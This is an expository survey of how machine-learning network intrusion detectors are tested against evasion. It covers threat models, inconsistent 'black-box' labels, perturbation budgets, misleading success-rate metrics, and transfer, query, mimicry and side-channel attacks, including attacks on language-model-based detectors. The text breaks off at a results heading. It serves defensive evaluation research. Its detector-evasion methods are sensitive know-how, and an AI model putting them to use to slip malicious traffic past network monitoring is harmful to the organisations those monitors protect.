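# Model-agnostic and model-specific adversaries in the evaluation of intrusion detectors

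## How detectors are tested against evasion

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic, or activity on a single computer, and labels it benign or malicious. Older detectors rely on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that signatures give few false alarms but go out of date quickly and miss new attacks. Anomaly detectors instead model normal behaviour and flag departures from it, which catches some unknown attacks but produces more false alarms. Designers now often build detectors with machine learning, so that a model learns the difference between benign and malicious traffic from examples and experts have fewer rules to maintain.

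Small, well-chosen changes to an input can flip a learned detector's output, and attackers have a good deal of control over the traffic they send. Researchers therefore test these detectors by altering malicious traffic to evade them and measuring how much the detectors still catch. Some tests assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's inner workings, while others assume one who builds the attack for that specific detector. The same detector can score very differently under the two kinds of test.

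### From a connection to an alert

Suppose someone runs a password-guessing program against a company's login server. Every guess opens a connection that passes through traffic capture, feature extraction and classification, the three stages that Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*.

A monitor on the network first copies the packets. Software then groups the packets of each connection into a flow and summarizes it as a row of numbers, called features. These include how long the connection lasted, how many packets went each way, how large they were, and how much time passed between them. Most learned detectors ignore the packets' contents, because inspecting them takes a lot of computation and encryption can make it impossible. Some features cover several connections, which helps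 reveal attacks such as a hundred login attempts in a minute, where each attempt looks ordinary on its own. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) ran detectors live on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, and computed 154 features per connection. These included statistics over the preceding 3 to 60 seconds, such as the share of connections that had failed.

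The classifier turns the row of numbers into a score, say 0.93, where higher means more suspicious, and the detector raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold τ. In symbols, traffic *t* gives features *x* = *E*(*t*), the classifier gives a score *C*(*x*), and the detector raises an alert when *C*(*x*) > τ. The choice of τ determines how many false alarms the operator must handle. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) set τ at the 99th percentile of the scores of 20,000 benign flows reserved for this purpose, so that about 1% of benign flows would trigger an alert. On a test set with 40,000 benign flows, that means about 400 false alarms.

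Researchers have used quite different classifiers in the last stage. Tree ensembles such as random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM combine the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts a flow through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. Their score stays flat until a feature crosses a cut-off value, then jumps. Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums, and anyone who has a copy of the network can calculate its gradient, which is how the score would respond to a small change in each feature. Some anomaly detectors train on benign traffic alone and score a flow by how unusual it looks. They perform poorly at a strict threshold because benign traffic also contains many unusual flows. The two that Zaro tested, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows at the 1% setting.

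Language models are the newest type of detector. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, describes a detector that converts the flow record to text, which the language model then labels. *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026), a study of detection in 5G networks, gives the language model Mistral a list of feature names and values and instructs it to reply with one word, Benign or Malicious. This reply includes no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), the language model RoBERTa receives the name of every feature while the tree ensembles receive only the values, so a difference in their results may come from the input format as much as from the model.

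### Measuring evasion

An evasion attack changes malicious activity after the detector has been trained, so that the detector labels the activity benign. Tampering with the training data is a separate threat, called poisoning. Han and colleagues add the condition that the altered traffic must still do its malicious work. For example, a password-guessing attack must still send passwords. Many evaluations alter the feature row directly instead of the packets, which is simpler but leaves open whether any real traffic would produce that row.

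Almost any detector will fail if the attacker may change everything, so evaluators cap the change. The cap is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. A common rule lets no feature move further than ε from its original value:

max<sub>i</sub> |*x*′<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε,

with features outside the attacker's control, such as the size of the server's replies, held fixed. The number means little without its scale. Zaro measures features on a logarithmic scale, where a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature and a budget of 0.5 multiplies it by about five. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 over its range in the training data, so a budget of 0.05 is 5% of that range. For a feature that counts bytes on busy connections, this can be several thousand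 bytes. Two studies that both report results "at 0.05" may have tested attackers of very different strength.

The simplest measure of an evasion test's outcome is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of benign flows trigger an alert, then reports the share of malicious flows that do. Without the fixed rate, a detector could score well by flagging everything. Measures that average over all thresholds can also mislead. Zaro trained XGBoost on data without port scans and then tested it on port scans. A randomly picked scan scored higher than a randomly picked benign flow about 95% of the time, yet the detector caught only 10% of the scans at a 1% false-positive rate. An evasion attack doesn't change benign traffic, so the number of false alarms stays the same. For that reason, *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion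 Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) mainly reports the detection rate under attack.

Many studies report the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that evade the detector. This rate depends on which inputs the denominator includes. For example, detectors A and B might catch 970 and 430 of the same 1,000 malicious flows before any alteration. An attack might then hide one fifth of the flows each detector had caught, while the flows each had missed stay missed.

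| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before alteration | 970 | 430 |
| Newly missed after alteration | 194 | 86 |
| Detection rate after alteration | 77.6% | 34.4% |
| Success rate, counting all altered flows | 22.4% | 65.6% |
| Success rate, counting only flows caught before | 20% | 20% |

Detector B is three times as vulnerable as detector A by one count and equally vulnerable by the other. B is the worse detector, but most of its misses would have occurred without any attempt at evasion.

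The attack in this example is invented, but the starting rates are real. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compares fifteen detectors, and the rates are those of a random forest and of linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical classifier. Alatawi calculates attack success as a share of all altered inputs. The paper reports the average success rate against undefended detectors as 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the results, so that average is a poor reference point in any case. In the study of language-model classifiers, Li divides only by inputs that the detector first classified correctly. Li's main figure also includes benign traffic and counts any wrong label as a success, even when the detector mistakes one kind of attack for another and would still raise an alert. On the HIKARI-2021 dataset, the average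 attack success rate against the language models is 0.31 by that measure and 0.57 without benign traffic.

An attack's success rate is uninformative when the detector already misses every malicious input. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) covers detectors that treat computers as points and connections as lines between them. On one dataset, none of the three detectors under attack flagged any malicious connections at its own threshold, even before any alteration. The success rate of an attack on them would be 100% if it counted all altered inputs, and undefined (zero divided by zero) if it counted only inputs caught before alteration.

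### Two adversaries

A model-agnostic adversary uses none of the target detector's internals, such as its architecture, parameters or gradients, but may still know which features the detector uses. The adversary may train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and attack that, or send traffic to the detector and observe its outputs. A model-specific adversary bases the attack on the internals or defence of one particular detector, for instance by following its gradient to lower its score.

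The more familiar labels "black-box" and "white-box" do not match the division between model-agnostic and model-specific attackers. The black-box attacker in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) can query the detector, while Han and colleagues' black-box attacker gets no output from it. North and colleagues' white-box attacker is still model-agnostic because it receives the full feature row but no model parameters.

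The term "model-agnostic" is ambiguous. It often describes a method that can run on any model. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) calls its defence model-agnostic in this sense, although the experiments use a random forest. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) does the same because its defence puts no restriction on the classifier it protects. The term can also describe an evaluation that uses a shared-example attack, in which the evaluator makes one set of altered inputs and gives it unchanged to every detector. In a per-target attack, the evaluator runs the attack separately against each detector, so each receives different altered inputs.

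A query attack can be model-agnostic as a method but produce model-specific flows. Zaro used one that tries shifting each feature the attacker may change by the full budget, and keeps the shift if the detector's score falls. It works on a forest or a neural network without modification because it needs only a score. But every step responds to the scores of one detector, so the resulting flows fit that detector alone. Alatawi instead ran two query methods, HopSkipJump and ZOO, on a single neural network and passed the results to the other fourteen detectors. A reader therefore cannot tell from an attack's name which kind of test took place.

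| Attack | Uses the target's internals? | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zaro: gradient attack on a surrogate | No | Same for all detectors |
| Zaro: query attack | No | New for each detector |
| Zaro: gradient attack on the target | Yes | New for each detector |
| Li: attacks on an XGBoost surrogate | No | Same for all detectors |
| Alatawi: query methods run on one neural network | No, for the other fourteen | Same for all detectors |
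| North and colleagues: attacker that learns from verdicts | No | New for each detector, by design |

One of Zaro's detectors, a small convolutional neural network, shows how much this matters. It catches 99.9% of known attacks when they are unaltered. At the largest budget, it still caught 75.8% of flows altered on a surrogate, but only 22.0% when the attack followed the network's own gradient and 18.7% under the query attack. The surrogate and query attacks both use no internals, yet their results differ by 57 points, while the gradient and query attacks, both fitted to the network, differ by about 3. Zaro ran the query attack on fewer flows and treats this budget as a stress test beyond what a realistic attacker would manage, but neither point could account for a 57-point gap. The pattern was less clear for a second neural network, a transformer, which caught 97.4% of flows under the surrogate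 attack, 82.4% under the gradient attack and 66.7% under the query attack.

The last row of the table says "by design" because a test meant to attack each detector separately can end up using the same attack on all of them. North and colleagues trained a new attacker against each of three detectors, rewarding it whenever a probe passed as normal. When they hid the features from the attacker, two of their three runs produced exactly the same sequence of actions against all three detectors. The attackers had started from the same random seed and had nothing to observe, which may explain the match, but the researchers could not determine the cause.

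### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack produces an altered flow that gets past the detector, which anyone can check, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have worked. Han and colleagues say that an attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness. Let *D*\* be the detection rate that the best possible attack within the budget would leave. Any actual attack leaves a rate *D* ≥ *D*\*, and the difference, called the search gap, is usually unknown.

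Occasionally an evaluation can prove that no permitted change would bring a flow below the detection threshold. Zaro used an exact solver to do this for the tree ensembles. At a budget of 0.2, the solver proved it for at least 99.8% of the flows tested on the random forest. For the neural networks, Zaro had only the results of the attacks that were run, and says that a stronger attack could only lower their scores.

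A detector that does well against a white-box attack may do worse against a black-box one. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) argues that a model that withstands white-box attacks must also resist the weaker black-box kind. This is true of an ideal attacker, who could always ignore the extra knowledge and do what the less informed attacker does, but not necessarily of the attack an evaluator actually runs. At a budget of 0.2, Zaro's convolutional network caught 97.0% of flows under the gradient attack on its own parameters, but 90.9% under the query attack, which used none of them. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* also gives its attacker full access to the neural networks but attacks its random forest through a surrogate, so the scores of its detectors come from different adversaries.

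## What the attacker knows, observes and controls

An attacker who doesn't know a detector's internals may still have a copy of its training data, a list of its features, or a way to find out which connections raised an alert. Each of these helps in a different way, so a threat model has to state them separately. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* provides a framework with five elements for this purpose, and uses "power" to mean what the attacker knows or can do about each one.

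| Element | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data | Access to the data that trained the detector | Read, write or no access |
| Feature Set | Knowledge of the features the detector uses | None, partial or full |
| Detection Model | Knowledge of the trained model | None, partial or full |
| Oracle | Feedback from the detector's output on the attacker's input | Absent, limited or unlimited |
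| Manipulation Depth | Where the attacker makes the change | The traffic itself (problem space) or the features (feature space) |

Read access to the training data lets an attacker train a similar detector, and write access lets the attacker poison the data. Neither kind of access necessarily reveals the features, because an organization may store raw packets and calculate the features just before training. But an experienced attacker can guess many features without any access, since most detectors measure similar properties of a connection.

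The framework assumes that the attacker already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to stay unnoticed. Under this framework, the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. It treats full knowledge of a detector built in-house as unrealistic. The attacker would have to break into some of the best-protected machines on the network to get that knowledge, and an attacker who controlled the detector would have more direct ways to reach their goal than evasion.

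Li's attack on language-model detectors shows why an evaluator should fill in all five elements. The attacker has labelled training data, knows every feature and changes feature rows directly. A description that mentioned only that it never queries the target and knows nothing about the target's model would make it sound weak. Anyone can download the public benchmark data that Li used, but a company that trains a detector on its own traffic has no reason to publish that traffic. Against such a company, the same attacker would need powers that are unrealistic under the framework.

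The five elements should also specify what kind of feedback the attacker gets and which features the attacker can reach. Oracle covers only the amount of feedback, but the kind matters because the attacker can tell from a score whether a small change helped, while a verdict stays the same until the flow crosses the threshold. Manipulation Depth covers only where the attacker makes a change.

### Different attackers called "black-box"

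Papers on intrusion detection apply the word "black-box" to attackers with very different powers. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds evasive flows packet by packet using the detector's feedback. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) gives the attacker only indirect signs of the detector at work, such as slower responses. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) rules out even those signs and lets the attacker change only the timing of their own packets. The table compares these attackers with attackers from the previous section and gives the label each paper uses.

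| Paper and its label | Training data | Features | Feedback from the detector | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li: "black-box" | Read access | All known | None | Feature rows |
| North and colleagues: "black-box" | None | Hidden | Verdict on every probe | Live probes |
| North and colleagues: "gray-box" | None | Values of the top 20 | Verdict on every probe | Live probes |
| North and colleagues: "white-box" | None | Values of all 154 | Verdict on every probe | Live probes |
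| You and colleagues: "gray-box" | Not specified | Unknown | Available | Packet-level features |
| *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*: "black-box" | None | Inferred by probing | Verdicts or indirect signals, no scores | Traffic the attacker sends |
| Ennaji and colleagues (2025): "black-box" | None | Inferred by probing | Indirect signals only | Traffic the attacker sends |
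| Ennaji and colleagues (2026): "black-box, zero-query" | None | Unknown | None | Timing of the attacker's own packets |

None of these attackers has the detector's parameters, not even the one North and colleagues call "white-box". Their "black-box" attacker is nearly the same as the "gray-box" attacker of You and colleagues, since both get feedback but know neither the features nor the model. Li's "black-box" attacker knows every feature but gets no feedback.

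For their "gray-box" setting, North and colleagues ranked features by their importance to each trained detector and used the ranking to choose the 20 that the attacker sees. They read the ranking from the model itself for XGBoost, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the output for the neural networks. The attacker therefore gets a hint about the detector's internals that the "white-box" attacker, who sees all 154 values without a ranking, does not get. Because of this, the three settings don't form a simple scale from less knowledge to more, which matters for interpreting the finding that more visibility did not steadily improve evasion.

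The meaning of "black-box" can vary even within a paper. Ennaji and colleagues (2025) define a black-box attacker in their background section as one who can access a model's outputs, such as predictions or confidence scores, but their own attacker gets neither. They also criticize earlier black-box studies for relying on repeated queries or on data similar to the target's. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) do not consider an attack black-box if the attacker knows in detail how the target extracts and selects its features, so Li's attack would not qualify.

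### When the detector returns no answer

Unlike a web service, which replies to its users, an intrusion detector sends its alerts to a security administrator, so an attacker who needs feedback has to get it some other way. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes three situations in which that is possible.

- The detector may be connected to a system that blocks suspicious traffic automatically. The attacker can then check which connections reach their destination, but has to know that the detector caused the block.
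- The attacker may gain access to the detector's logs or console, which is unlikely because only administrators can normally open them.
- The organization may use a commercial product. The attacker can buy a copy and test it without limit, but has to find out which product it is and imitate the organization's network and settings.

Without these, the attacker can only wait for the staff to react to an alert. That reaction may take a long time and is hard to interpret.

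Queries are also risky because each one adds suspicious traffic to the network. A careful attacker would spread them over days or weeks, which makes the campaign longer and more expensive. The team that proposed the framework considered a few dozen queries acceptable in one botnet study. The port-scan attacker of North and colleagues sent 10,000 probes in each main training run. The researchers say that allowing so many probes suits long reconnaissance, or practice against a similar deployment, better than it suits targets in general.

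Some researchers model an attacker who cannot see the detector's answers and relies instead on side channels, which are physical or timing traces of a system's work. In Ennaji and colleagues (2025), the attacker makes small changes to traffic and watches response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. If one of these measures shifts after a change, the attacker infers that the detector is sensitive to the altered feature.

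An outsider may not be able to get this information. Reading processor and memory use normally requires access to the detector's machine. Many detectors examine a copy of the traffic without delaying the original packets, so the delay an attacker experiences may have nothing to do with the detector. Even measurements that do come from the detector mostly reflect how much computation it did, and the random forest in that study does about the same amount whether it labels a flow benign or malicious. elShehaby and Matrawy add that these measures vary with network load and hardware, and that an attacker must stay on the network for a long time to collect them, and administrators may notice the attacker in that time.

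*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* uses a single threat model in which the attacker may see a benign-or-malicious decision or infer one from external signs such as latency. "Observable behaviour" can therefore mean anything from a clear decision to a slight delay. A defence that disrupts faint timing signals may not stop an attacker who sees the decisions, so an evaluation should test the two cases separately.

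In Ennaji and colleagues (2026), the attacker observes only the timing of their own traffic. Many detectors compute features over fixed time windows, so the attacker has to guess how long the windows last and when they begin. The researchers argue that common software uses only a few default lengths, and they also tested what happens when the guess is wrong. Even an attack without queries may therefore depend on some knowledge of how the detector prepares its data.

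### Knowing a feature and controlling it

Knowing that a detector measures the size of a server's replies doesn't help an attacker who can't change those replies. Li divides features into three groups by how much an attacker at the sending end of a connection can control them.

| Group | Who or what determines the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable | The attacker's own machine | Bytes sent by the source |
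| Indirectly controllable | The attacker's behaviour over many connections | Connection rate |
| Uncontrollable | The other end, the network or the monitor | Bytes sent by the destination |

Li then lets the attack change only the features in the first group, each by at most ε. Even with the same ε, the share of features the attacker can change depends on the dataset: 14 of 25 in CIC-IDS-2018 (56%), 20 of 41 in NSL-KDD (49%) and 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 (30%).

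The grouping also depends on the attacker's position. Li's attacker controls only the source, so it cannot change the destination's bytes. The attacker in the 2021 framework has taken over a machine inside the network and may also run the outside server it connects to. An attacker who controls both ends can also choose the size and timing of the replies. An evaluator who used Li's groups for a test on this kind of botnet traffic would therefore hold fixed some features that the attacker can change.

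Even the features an attacker can change have limits. elShehaby and Matrawy note that a flag can't go above 1, a packet can't have negative length, and some protocol numbers have no assigned meaning. Features also constrain each other. For example, an attacker can't lengthen a connection while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. A defender can use these limits by choosing features that are hard to change through traffic. An attacker who guesses that the detector uses the usual features may then be wrong.

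### Why an altered row may match no traffic

Suppose a flow carries 10,000 bytes in 100 packets, so the average packet has 100 bytes. An attack on the feature row raises the byte count to 12,000 and leaves the other two values unchanged. The classifier can process this row, but no connection could produce it, because 12,000 bytes in 100 packets is an average of 120 bytes per packet.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the general difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. The feature extraction *E*, which turns traffic *t* into a row *x*, usually has no inverse. Some rows correspond to no traffic, and others to many different flows. An attack in feature space looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels *x* + δ benign. A real attacker needs altered traffic *t*′ that produces this row, or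 one close enough to evade the detector, and such traffic may not exist.

The attacker must therefore change the traffic and accept what this does to the features. In symbols,

*E*(*t*′) = *x* + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is everything else that changed along with it. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unwanted changes side-effect features. In the example, adding data to the packets would raise the average packet size as well as the byte count. The additional change might help the attacker, or it might push the score back above the threshold.

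Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that anyone designing an attack on real objects should define. The first is the set of available changes, which may allow adding material but not removing it. The altered object must also keep its function, which they check by running the same tests on the original and the altered version. It must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and it must survive any processing outside the learned model. On a network, for example, a computer that receives a packet with a faulty header will discard it, so a change that corrupts the header makes the attack fail even if the classifier does not detect it.

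Li reports that no altered row violated the controllability rule, but this only confirms that the software left the other two groups unchanged. Li acknowledges that the method can produce fractional packet counts and contradictory features, and doesn't check whether the altered flow would still do harm. The strict rule can also exclude traffic that a real attacker could send. For example, an attacker can raise the data rate by sending more data in the same time, but the rule holds the rate fixed because it belongs to the indirectly controllable group. A test on feature rows can therefore include impossible traffic and also miss traffic that is possible.

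You et al. avoid some of these contradictions by generating the size, timing and flags of each packet and then computing the flow's features from all the packets, so the totals and averages have to agree. This doesn't by itself preserve the attack's purpose, because a flood meant to overwhelm a server fails if the attacker slows it too much. The researchers therefore also reward their attack program for keeping properties such as a high sending rate.

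These constraints make evasion harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues altered working Android malware to evade both DREBIN, a malware classifier, and a hardened version of it. They used a dataset of about 170,000 apps, and each evasive app took a few minutes on average to make. They also found that a cap on changes in feature space is less relevant when the attacker alters real objects. Software and network traffic differ, but the result is a good reason not to treat the gap between feature rows and real objects as a defence in itself.

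### How much real attackers know

Many researchers defend limited-knowledge tests as the realistic ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that a real attacker can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that nobody designs these systems for outsiders to query. On this view, the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. elShehaby and Matrawy agree that blind changes are practical, but warn that such changes can make malicious traffic easier to detect.

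However, an attacker may need only a little knowledge to evade detection. The 2021 framework paper discusses an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which the attacker knew some of the features, got no feedback and altered real traffic. Detection fell from 99.9% to 70%.

Direct evidence about real attackers is scarce. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial machine learning. In a 2023 presentation of this work, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no case of an attacker using gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords.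 In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

This supports the claim that simple tricks work, but it's weaker evidence that attackers never use sophisticated ones. The company supplied pages its detector was uncertain about, which would exclude any page the detector confidently labelled benign. A successful evasion may never reach an incident database, and an altered page or flow doesn't show how the attacker designed it. The presentation's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence also concerns phishing, where anyone can publish a page and see whether browsers block it.

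Human skill can replace some computation. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a hidden phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the query count was a poor measure of total effort.

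The assumption that attackers get no feedback is harder to defend for AI systems in general. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of real incidents and authorized tests in which AI systems were attacked. The typical attack begins with a feedback channel that allows unlimited queries. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes how Google Chrome's phishing filter once gave researchers such a channel. The filter came with the browser, so they could test as many pages as they liked. They worked out much of how it functioned and lowered one page's score from 0.99 to 0.45.

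These cases are consistent with the argument about intrusion detectors, because attackers can be expected to query systems that return a response. They suggest that whether to assume an attacker can query a detector depends on how an organization deploys it. Ruling out queries is reasonable for a detector that an organization built itself and that only raises alerts. It's less reasonable for a commercial product that an attacker can buy, or for a detector that blocks traffic automatically.

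An attacker can learn about a detector's features more easily than about its model. Public datasets list them, and standard software computes them, although an organization may select or transform them in its own way. Training data is harder to obtain, yet even studies of supposedly practical attacks can assume that the attacker has a lot of it. In a botnet study by Debicha and colleagues, the attacker has half of the target's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that anyone could collect that much by watching network traffic.

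Insiders and leaks can reveal the rest. elShehaby and Matrawy consider insider knowledge of the features highly unlikely, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* cites a leak at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, that could have let an attacker download information about its models. A leak from a vendor of intrusion detectors could expose every customer using the same product. Even if insider knowledge and leaks are rare, a test that gives the attacker full knowledge can serve as a worst case.

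Knowledge of a model can also go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy attacked three detectors using their gradients, then retrained the detectors on newer data and repeated the attacks with the old gradients. After one day's retraining, all three were back above 90% accuracy, although the experiment covered only three days of one dataset. Retraining doesn't necessarily change the features a detector uses, so an attacker who has learned only the features may be able to use that knowledge longer than one who has stolen the parameters.

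## Attacks that do not use the detector's internals

An attacker who has no copy of the detector can try to evade it in several ways. They can make malicious traffic resemble benign traffic, or change it at random, without using any model. They can train a surrogate model and look for traffic that evades it. Or they can send traffic to the detector and adjust it according to the outputs. These methods apply to any kind of detector, but each depends on having benign traffic worth imitating, a surrogate that resembles the detector, or a way to see the detector's outputs.

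### Mimicry and random change

In mimicry and random attacks, the changes to the malicious traffic do not depend on which detector receives it. In a mimicry attack, the attacker compares the packet sizes, timing and other statistics of malicious traffic with those of a sample of benign traffic, then changes the malicious traffic to bring the two closer. Attackers can also use mimicry against detectors that monitor a single computer. In a random attack, the attacker needs only the malicious traffic and makes arbitrary changes that leave the malicious activity working, hoping that some of them help it evade detection.

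Han and colleagues used two random changes as baselines for their own attack. One spread packets out in time and the other duplicated part of the traffic. They tested both on six classifiers, each with two feature sets, using traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) and from a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target. Of the 48 resulting evasion rates, 33 were below 10% and only one was above 30%. That one came from spreading out the botnet's packets, which hid 63% of the malicious traffic that a neural-network detector had caught. The same change hid only 0.2% of what an isolation forest had caught with the same features.

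Random changes can reveal a fragile detector, but a low evasion rate shows only that random changes were rarely enough to evade it. Mimicry is more directed, but it assumes that the attacker imitates the statistics the detector measures and that the attacker's benign sample resembles normal traffic on the target's network. It can also fail when benign traffic is varied. A video call and a software update are both benign, but a flow halfway between them may look like neither. Some malicious traffic also differs so much from benign traffic that changing it enough to look normal would stop the attack from working.

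### Transfer from a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker tests changes on a surrogate model instead of the target. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, say the attacker must supply the surrogate, its training data, and a feature extractor. The attacker trains the surrogate to tell benign from malicious traffic. Since they own it, they can read its gradients and query it as often as they like. They alter malicious flows until the surrogate labels them benign, then send the altered flows to the target and hope that it labels them benign too.

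An invented example shows why either outcome is possible. Suppose two detectors measure a flow's rate and size, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Detector A computes 2 × rate + size, detector B computes rate + 2 × size, and each raises an alert when its result is above 12.

| Flow | Rate | Size | Score on A | Score on B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | Both raise an alert |
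| Altered version 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | Evades both |
| Altered version 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | Evades A only |

If A is the surrogate and B the target, only version 1 transfers. Both versions score 10 on A, so the attacker can't tell from the surrogate which one will work. An attacker who prefers the smallest total change would wrongly choose version 2, because it moves the features by 4 points in total and version 1 moves them by 5.

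Altered inputs made to fool one detector can also fool others, at rates that depend on the type of model. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), split each of two datasets into five parts and trained a neural network on each part. They then attacked each network using its own gradients and tested the altered feature rows on the other four. One attack chose new changes for every row. The other applied one fixed change to all rows, using the features that the first attack had changed most often. Of the rows that fooled one network, an average of 73% for the first attack and 97% for the second also fooled another. Other kinds of model were harder to fool. The rates ranged from 8% to 50% for decision trees and from 17% to 62% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a row according to the most similar training rows.

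These rates exclude rows that failed against the network the researchers made them for. The attacks also changed feature rows directly and could switch a flow from one transport protocol to another, so the rates are better evidence of how similar the models are than of what an attacker could send.

Zhang, Han and colleagues found a much larger gap. With a neural network as the surrogate, only 0.64% and 3.40% of the altered inputs fooled XGBoost on two datasets. They got better results with a surrogate that combined neural networks and tree models and gave more weight to the models that were harder to fool. Because trees have no gradient, they estimated one by making small random changes to the input and measuring how the surrogate's score changed. With this surrogate and a method for choosing which features to change, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time on average across detectors.

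Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, combined transfer with mimicry. Their attack moves a malicious flow towards the average benign flow in growing steps, tries different combinations of three features, and uses the surrogate model to decide when to stop. They trained four kinds of model for the attacker and four for the defender, all of which scored above 90% on the usual detection measures before the attack. The attack reduced the defender's detection rate to between 47% and 69%, depending on the pair of models.

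The attacker in this study is supposed to build an imitation of the target's network and collect traffic there. In the experiment, the attacker and the defender each received half of the same dataset, so the test left out any difference between a real network and an attacker's imitation of it. Zhang, Han and colleagues gave their attacker much less data, in one case only a random 1% of the target's training set, and still reported success rates of 90% to 96%. But the data still came from the target, and the surrogate used the same model design as the target. The result suggests that an attacker may not need much data, but it doesn't show that data from another network would work.

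### A transfer attack on real traffic

Han and colleagues designed a transfer attack that changes the traffic itself, so that every altered feature row comes from packets someone could send. Without any feedback from the target, the attack looks for altered traffic *t*′ that minimizes

*C*′(*E*′(*t*′)) + λ *d*(*t*′, *t*), with *t*′ in *M*(*t*).

*E*′ is the attacker's feature extractor and *C*′ is the surrogate, so the first term is the surrogate's maliciousness score for the altered traffic. The second term penalizes the altered traffic's distance *d* from the original traffic *t*, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. *M*(*t*) contains only versions of *t* that keep its malicious function.

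This is hard to solve directly because the changes can be combined in many ways, and feature extraction gives no gradient to follow back to the packets. The researchers therefore split the problem into two steps.

1. **Find a target row.** A pair of neural networks, called a generative adversarial network, learns what evasive features look like. The generator takes a malicious feature row and some random noise and produces a new row. The discriminator learns to tell these new rows from real benign ones and serves as the surrogate. The generator learns to fool it while staying close to the malicious row. The result is a feature row near the edge of what the surrogate considers benign.
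2. **Find traffic that comes close to it.** A program creates a group of altered versions of the traffic, extracts the features of each, and measures their distance from the target rows. It then moves every version towards the best ones found so far and repeats, a method called particle swarm optimization. The program may change timing and add packets, but it never deletes or reorders the original ones.

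The target row only guides the search, so it doesn't have to match any real traffic. This approach is a practical answer to the inverse feature-mapping problem Pierazzi and colleagues described, but it works only if a nearby feature row is also easier to reach with real traffic. Han and colleagues tested this and found a correlation of 0.87 between distance in feature space and the effort of changing the traffic. They kept only the cases in which the search had covered more than 70% of the distance, so the figure leaves out targets the search couldn't get close to.

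The study has two attackers. The "gray-box" attacker knows the detector's features and can compute them exactly. The "black-box" attacker knows some or none of them and fills the gaps with features that detectors commonly use. Both need benign traffic to train the surrogate. In the experiments, this traffic was separate from the test traffic but came from the same datasets, so the attacker had a good idea of what was normal on the target's network.

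#### Results on Kitsune

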